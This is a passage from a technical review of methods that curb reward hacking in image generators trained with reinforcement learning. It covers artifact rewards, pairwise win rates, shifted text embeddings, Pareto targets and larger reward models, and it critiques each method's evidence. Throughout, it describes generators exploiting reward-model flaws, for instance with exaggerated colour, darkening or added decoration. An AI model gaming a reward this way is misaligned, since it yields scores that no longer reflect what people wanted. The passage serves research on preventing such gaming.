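Realism rose in all ten comparisons. On the 1B model, going from two rewards to T2I-R1's four raised realism by only 0.014, while adding ArtifactReward to the original two raised it by 0.096. What a new reward measures seems to matter more than the number of rewards. Aesthetic scores fell wherever HPS was part of the reward, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated colour.

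On the 1B model, training on HPS alone had already raised realism above the base model's, so those results don't show that ArtifactReward corrects reward hacking in the formal sense. The 7B model is the better test because HPS alone lowered its realism. Adding ArtifactReward raised realism well above the base model's 0.547, but prompt consistency recovered only partly, to 0.426 against the base model's 0.434.

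The gains were smaller on a second benchmark, which uses two fine-tuned judge models. On the 1B model, ArtifactReward raised the perceptual score from 0.424 to 0.446 for HPS but only from 0.448 to 0.449 for HPS with Grounding DINO. GPT-4o's realism rating is also similar to ArtifactReward, which is based on a similar question to another vision-language model, so both may miss some of the same flaws.

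ArtifactReward therefore reduces the exploitable error, but it still scored the damaged image higher in 39 of the 202 pairs. Enough training could make those kinds of damage more common.

### Win rates instead of scores

Pref-GRPO ignores how large a difference in score is and uses only which image is better. For each prompt, the policy generates a group of $G=8$ images. A vision-language model called UnifiedReward-Think then compares every pair, and each image's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

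$$w_i=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\mathbf 1[\text{image } i \text{ beats image } j].$$

GRPO turns these win rates into advantages in the usual way.

Wang and colleagues argue that win rates spread out between 0 and 1, so GRPO no longer magnifies tiny differences. But GRPO still divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the extra spread. If the comparisons rank the three near-identical images with scores of 0.699, 0.700 and 0.701 in that order, the win rates are 0, 0.5 and 1, which give the same advantages as the raw scores.

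Win rates limit how much an extreme image that exploits the reward can influence the update. If one image in a group of eight scores far above seven nearly equal ones, its advantage from raw scores is about 2.65. With win rates and a clear ranking, the best image's advantage is 1.53, however far ahead it is. Win rates don't remove a consistent bias, though. If the judge always picks the darker of two similar images, a group of similar images will be ranked by darkness.

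Wang and colleagues separated the effect of win rates from the effect of a new judge by converting ordinary UnifiedReward scores into win rates. All the runs below used FLUX.

| Reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 61.30 | 62.92 | 22.42 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 22.88 | 1.38 | 6.31 |
| Win rates from those scores | 64.32 | 68.13 | 22.91 | 1.39 | 6.35 |
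| Win rates from the pairwise judge (Pref-GRPO) | 69.46 | 70.53 | 23.02 | 1.44 | 6.52 |

Switching from scores to win rates added 0.70 points on UniGenBench, and switching to the pairwise judge added another 5.14, with especially large gains in rendering text and in prompts that require logical reasoning. The benefit of win rates is clearer in the example images, where training on UnifiedReward scores gradually darkened the pictures and converting the same scores into win rates substantially reduced the darkening.

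When Wang and colleagues also reversed a random 10% of the comparisons during training, the UniGenBench score fell only to 67.92. Random errors like these tend to cancel out over many groups, so the test provides little evidence about what would happen if the judge systematically preferred some artifact.

The number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the group size, but the added time is manageable because the comparisons run in parallel. Calculating the rewards took 7 seconds per training step instead of 3 with groups of eight, and 22 seconds instead of 5 with groups of 16.

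Win rates also make training harder to monitor, because their average within a group is always one half if every comparison has a winner. A developer can't see progress or over-optimisation in the training reward and has to rely on separate measurements. Win rates don't directly protect variety either, because a group of near-copies still produces full-sized advantages.

### Shifting the text embedding

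Chen and colleagues try to correct the bias inside the reward model. The reward model HPSv2.1 converts the image and the prompt into embeddings and scores their cosine similarity. Chen and colleagues noticed that adding the word "realistic" to the prompt lowered the score of an overly glossy image. Their method, D2-Align, searches for a similar correction among all possible shifts of the prompt's embedding, including many that no single word would produce.

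In the first stage, the generator and reward model stay frozen while training learns a vector $b$. For a prompt embedding $e$, the method computes

$$e_\pm=\operatorname{normalize}(e\pm b),\qquad \tilde e=e_-+\omega\,(e_+-e_-),\qquad \omega=1.5,$$

and scores images against $\tilde e$ instead of $e$. Over 3,000 steps, it adjusts $b$ to raise the corrected scores of images from the original generator. In the second stage, $b$ stays fixed and the generator trains on the corrected score for 20 steps, using the gradient of the reward as DRaFT does.

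The first stage uses no human judgements of which images look too glossy. For a small $b$ perpendicular to $e$, the formula gives $\tilde e\approx e+2b$. The corrected score is therefore roughly the old score plus a bonus for images whose embeddings point along $b$. Since training fitted $b$ to the original generator's images, the bonus probably rewards images that look like them. D2-Align would then partly keep the model close to the original, as a KL penalty does.

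The results with HPS as the reward are good. The last four columns are the DivGenBench variety scores. A lower identity score means more varied faces.

| | HPS (proxy) | Aesthetic | ImageReward | GenEval | Identity | Style | Layout | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base FLUX | 0.310 | 6.417 | 1.670 | 0.663 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 6.068 | 1.664 | 0.522 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
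| DanceGRPO + learned vector | 0.319 | 6.353 | 1.677 | 0.641 | 0.278 | 0.205 | 0.604 | 0.437 |
| D2-Align | 0.343 | 6.450 | 1.771 | 0.636 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

D2-Align kept about two thirds of DanceGRPO's gain in HPS and beat the base model on all four variety scores. Of the quality scores shown here, only GenEval fell. When 20 people chose the best image from five models on 100 prompts, D2-Align got 48% of the votes for overall preference. Its lead was largest on preserving detail (62%) and smallest on colour (29%).

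D2-Align corrects the reward, but it also replaces DanceGRPO's 300 steps of policy gradient training with 20 steps of reward gradients, so comparing the two methods does not isolate the effect of the correction. Chen and colleagues therefore added the learned vector to DanceGRPO and changed nothing else, which is the fairest test of the correction.

It restored most of the lost GenEval score, and all four variety scores ended at least as good as the base model's. But the model kept only 18% of DanceGRPO's gain in HPS, and its ImageReward and PickScore were almost the same as the base model's, so much of the benefit in this test could come from the model changing less. Chen and colleagues also report that D2-Align did better than the same gradient-based training with an uncorrected reward, which is more direct evidence that the vector helps.

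### A separate target for each prompt

Ordinary reward training has no stopping point, so a plain white mug that already has the highest score it can honestly reach will acquire decoration. Ba and colleagues address this by giving each prompt its own target, based on what the original model can produce. Their method, Pareto-guided optimal transport, works as follows:

1. Generate 50 images for each prompt and score them with four rewards: CLIP, HPS, ICT and HP.
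2. Keep the images that no other image beats. One image beats another if it scores at least as high on every reward and higher on at least one. The images that remain form the Pareto front.
3. During training, find the new images that every image on the front beats, and match them to the front at the lowest total cost. The cost of a match is the squared distance between the two images' scores.
4. Reduce that cost by passing the gradient back through the rewards and the last two denoising steps.

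Suppose a front with two rewards contains images scoring (0.80, 0.60) and (0.70, 0.75). A new image scoring (0.65, 0.55) is worse than both on each reward, so training raises its scores towards theirs. Optimal transport matches the images in a batch to targets across the whole front, so they don't all move towards the same compromise between rewards. As an image reaches its target, the distance and its gradient shrink to zero, which gives training the stopping point it lacked.

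That stopping point disappears later in training, after the periodic checks for artifacts have led the method to drop HPS and CLIP. With only ICT and HP left, the front starts to include new images from the generator, so the target rises whenever the generator produces higher-scoring images. An image that wrongly scores high on both remaining rewards would join the front and become a target for the others.

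On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, 48% of the trained model's images beat the base model's on both ICT and HP, compared with 36% after training on HP alone, the next best result. On all four rewards together, the figures were 17% and 14%. Three scores not used in training also rose slightly: the aesthetic score from 6.28 to 6.36, PickScore from 22.74 to 22.82, and ImageReward from 1.15 to 1.18.

Ten annotators compared images for 300 prompts. They preferred the method's images to the base model's 76% of the time and to those from a weighted sum of all four rewards 80% of the time. They preferred the method's images to those from training on HP alone only 61% of the time, so choosing a good reward accounts for a large part of the result.

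The contribution of optimal transport is harder to estimate. In the ablation, removing it lowered the share of images that improved on both ICT and HP from 48% to 18%. But that version has the same four-reward results as a baseline in the main comparison, and the two-reward share given for that baseline is 28%. Removing the stage that updates the front lowered the share from 48% to 39%, so letting the target rise helped on these measures. The extra computation is small. Building the fronts took two hours, about 12% of training time, and each training step took 3% longer.

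### Larger and newer reward models

If training exploits a reward model's mistakes, a more accurate model should leave less to exploit. In *RewardDance*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested reward models with 1 billion to 26 billion parameters. The reward is the probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether one of two images for the same prompt is better than the other. They trained the generators with ReFL, which uses the reward's gradient. People then checked whether the images matched the prompts.

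| Reward model | Accuracy on outside data | FLUX: prompt match | Seedream 3.0: prompt match |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.0 | 74.1 |
| 1B | 69.1% | 70.7 | 74.9 |
| 2B | 69.6% | 72.4 | 75.3 |
| 4B | 71.9% | 72.2 | 79.5 |
| 8B | 71.9% | 73.0 | 81.6 |
| 26B | 80.9% | 73.6 | 84.8 |

Larger reward models clearly led to better prompt-following as scored by people, so the improvement isn't just a higher score on another proxy. A reward model's accuracy on data like its own training set predicted the results less well than its size did. The 4B reward model was less accurate on such data than the 2B model (65% against 69%), but training with it produced a better Seedream.

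Wu and colleagues also conclude that large reward models resist hacking and relieve mode collapse. They base this on how much rewards varied late in training, which was considerable with the 26B model but almost nothing with the 1B and 2B models. This is only indirect evidence about the images. The reward is a probability, so its spread has to shrink as its average approaches 1. With an average of 0.70 the standard deviation can be as high as 0.46, but with an average of 0.98 it can't exceed 0.14. If a small reward model soon scores nearly every image close to 1, its rewards will vary little even if the images stay diverse. Measuring the distances between images for the same prompt would show directly whether they did.

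Newer training data should also help. Ma and colleagues included recent generators and high-quality photographs in the data for HPSv3, and had 9 to 19 people judge each pair they sent to annotators. HPSv3 predicts a range for each score instead of a single number, so doubtful labels distort it less.

But the data stay fixed while the generator changes. *HPSv3++* (2026) reports that the standard deviation of HPSv3's scores within a group fell from 1.07 to 0.82 during reinforcement learning, and interprets this as the reward model becoming less able to tell good images from bad. The images were also becoming more alike, so even a perfect reward model might have given them closer scores.

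The updated model, HPSv3++, takes the stage of training as an extra input, and the spread of its scores grew from 1.23 to 2.67 instead. However, part of its training maximises the spread of scores within a group. In a test of that objective, accuracy on HPSv3's dataset stayed at about 77.5% for 3,000 steps, so the objective preserved accuracy but didn't improve it. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, so extra spread has no effect unless it changes the images' relative scores.

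The new labels are more promising. Annotators compared images from one recent generator, Qwen-Image, and judged prompt-following separately from visual quality. The quality criteria include plausible anatomy and the absence of obvious AI artifacts, which older preference scores often miss. HPSv3++ matches 79% of the quality judgements in its test set and 88% of the prompt-following judgements.

Filtering those labels could preserve some old errors, though. To remove mistakes, the developers discarded a human judgement whenever both HPSv3 and another vision-language model disagreed with it, and the final dataset excludes about 31% of the original pairs. Some of the discarded judgements were probably careless, but others may have correctly identified flaws that both models miss, and a better reward model needs those examples most.
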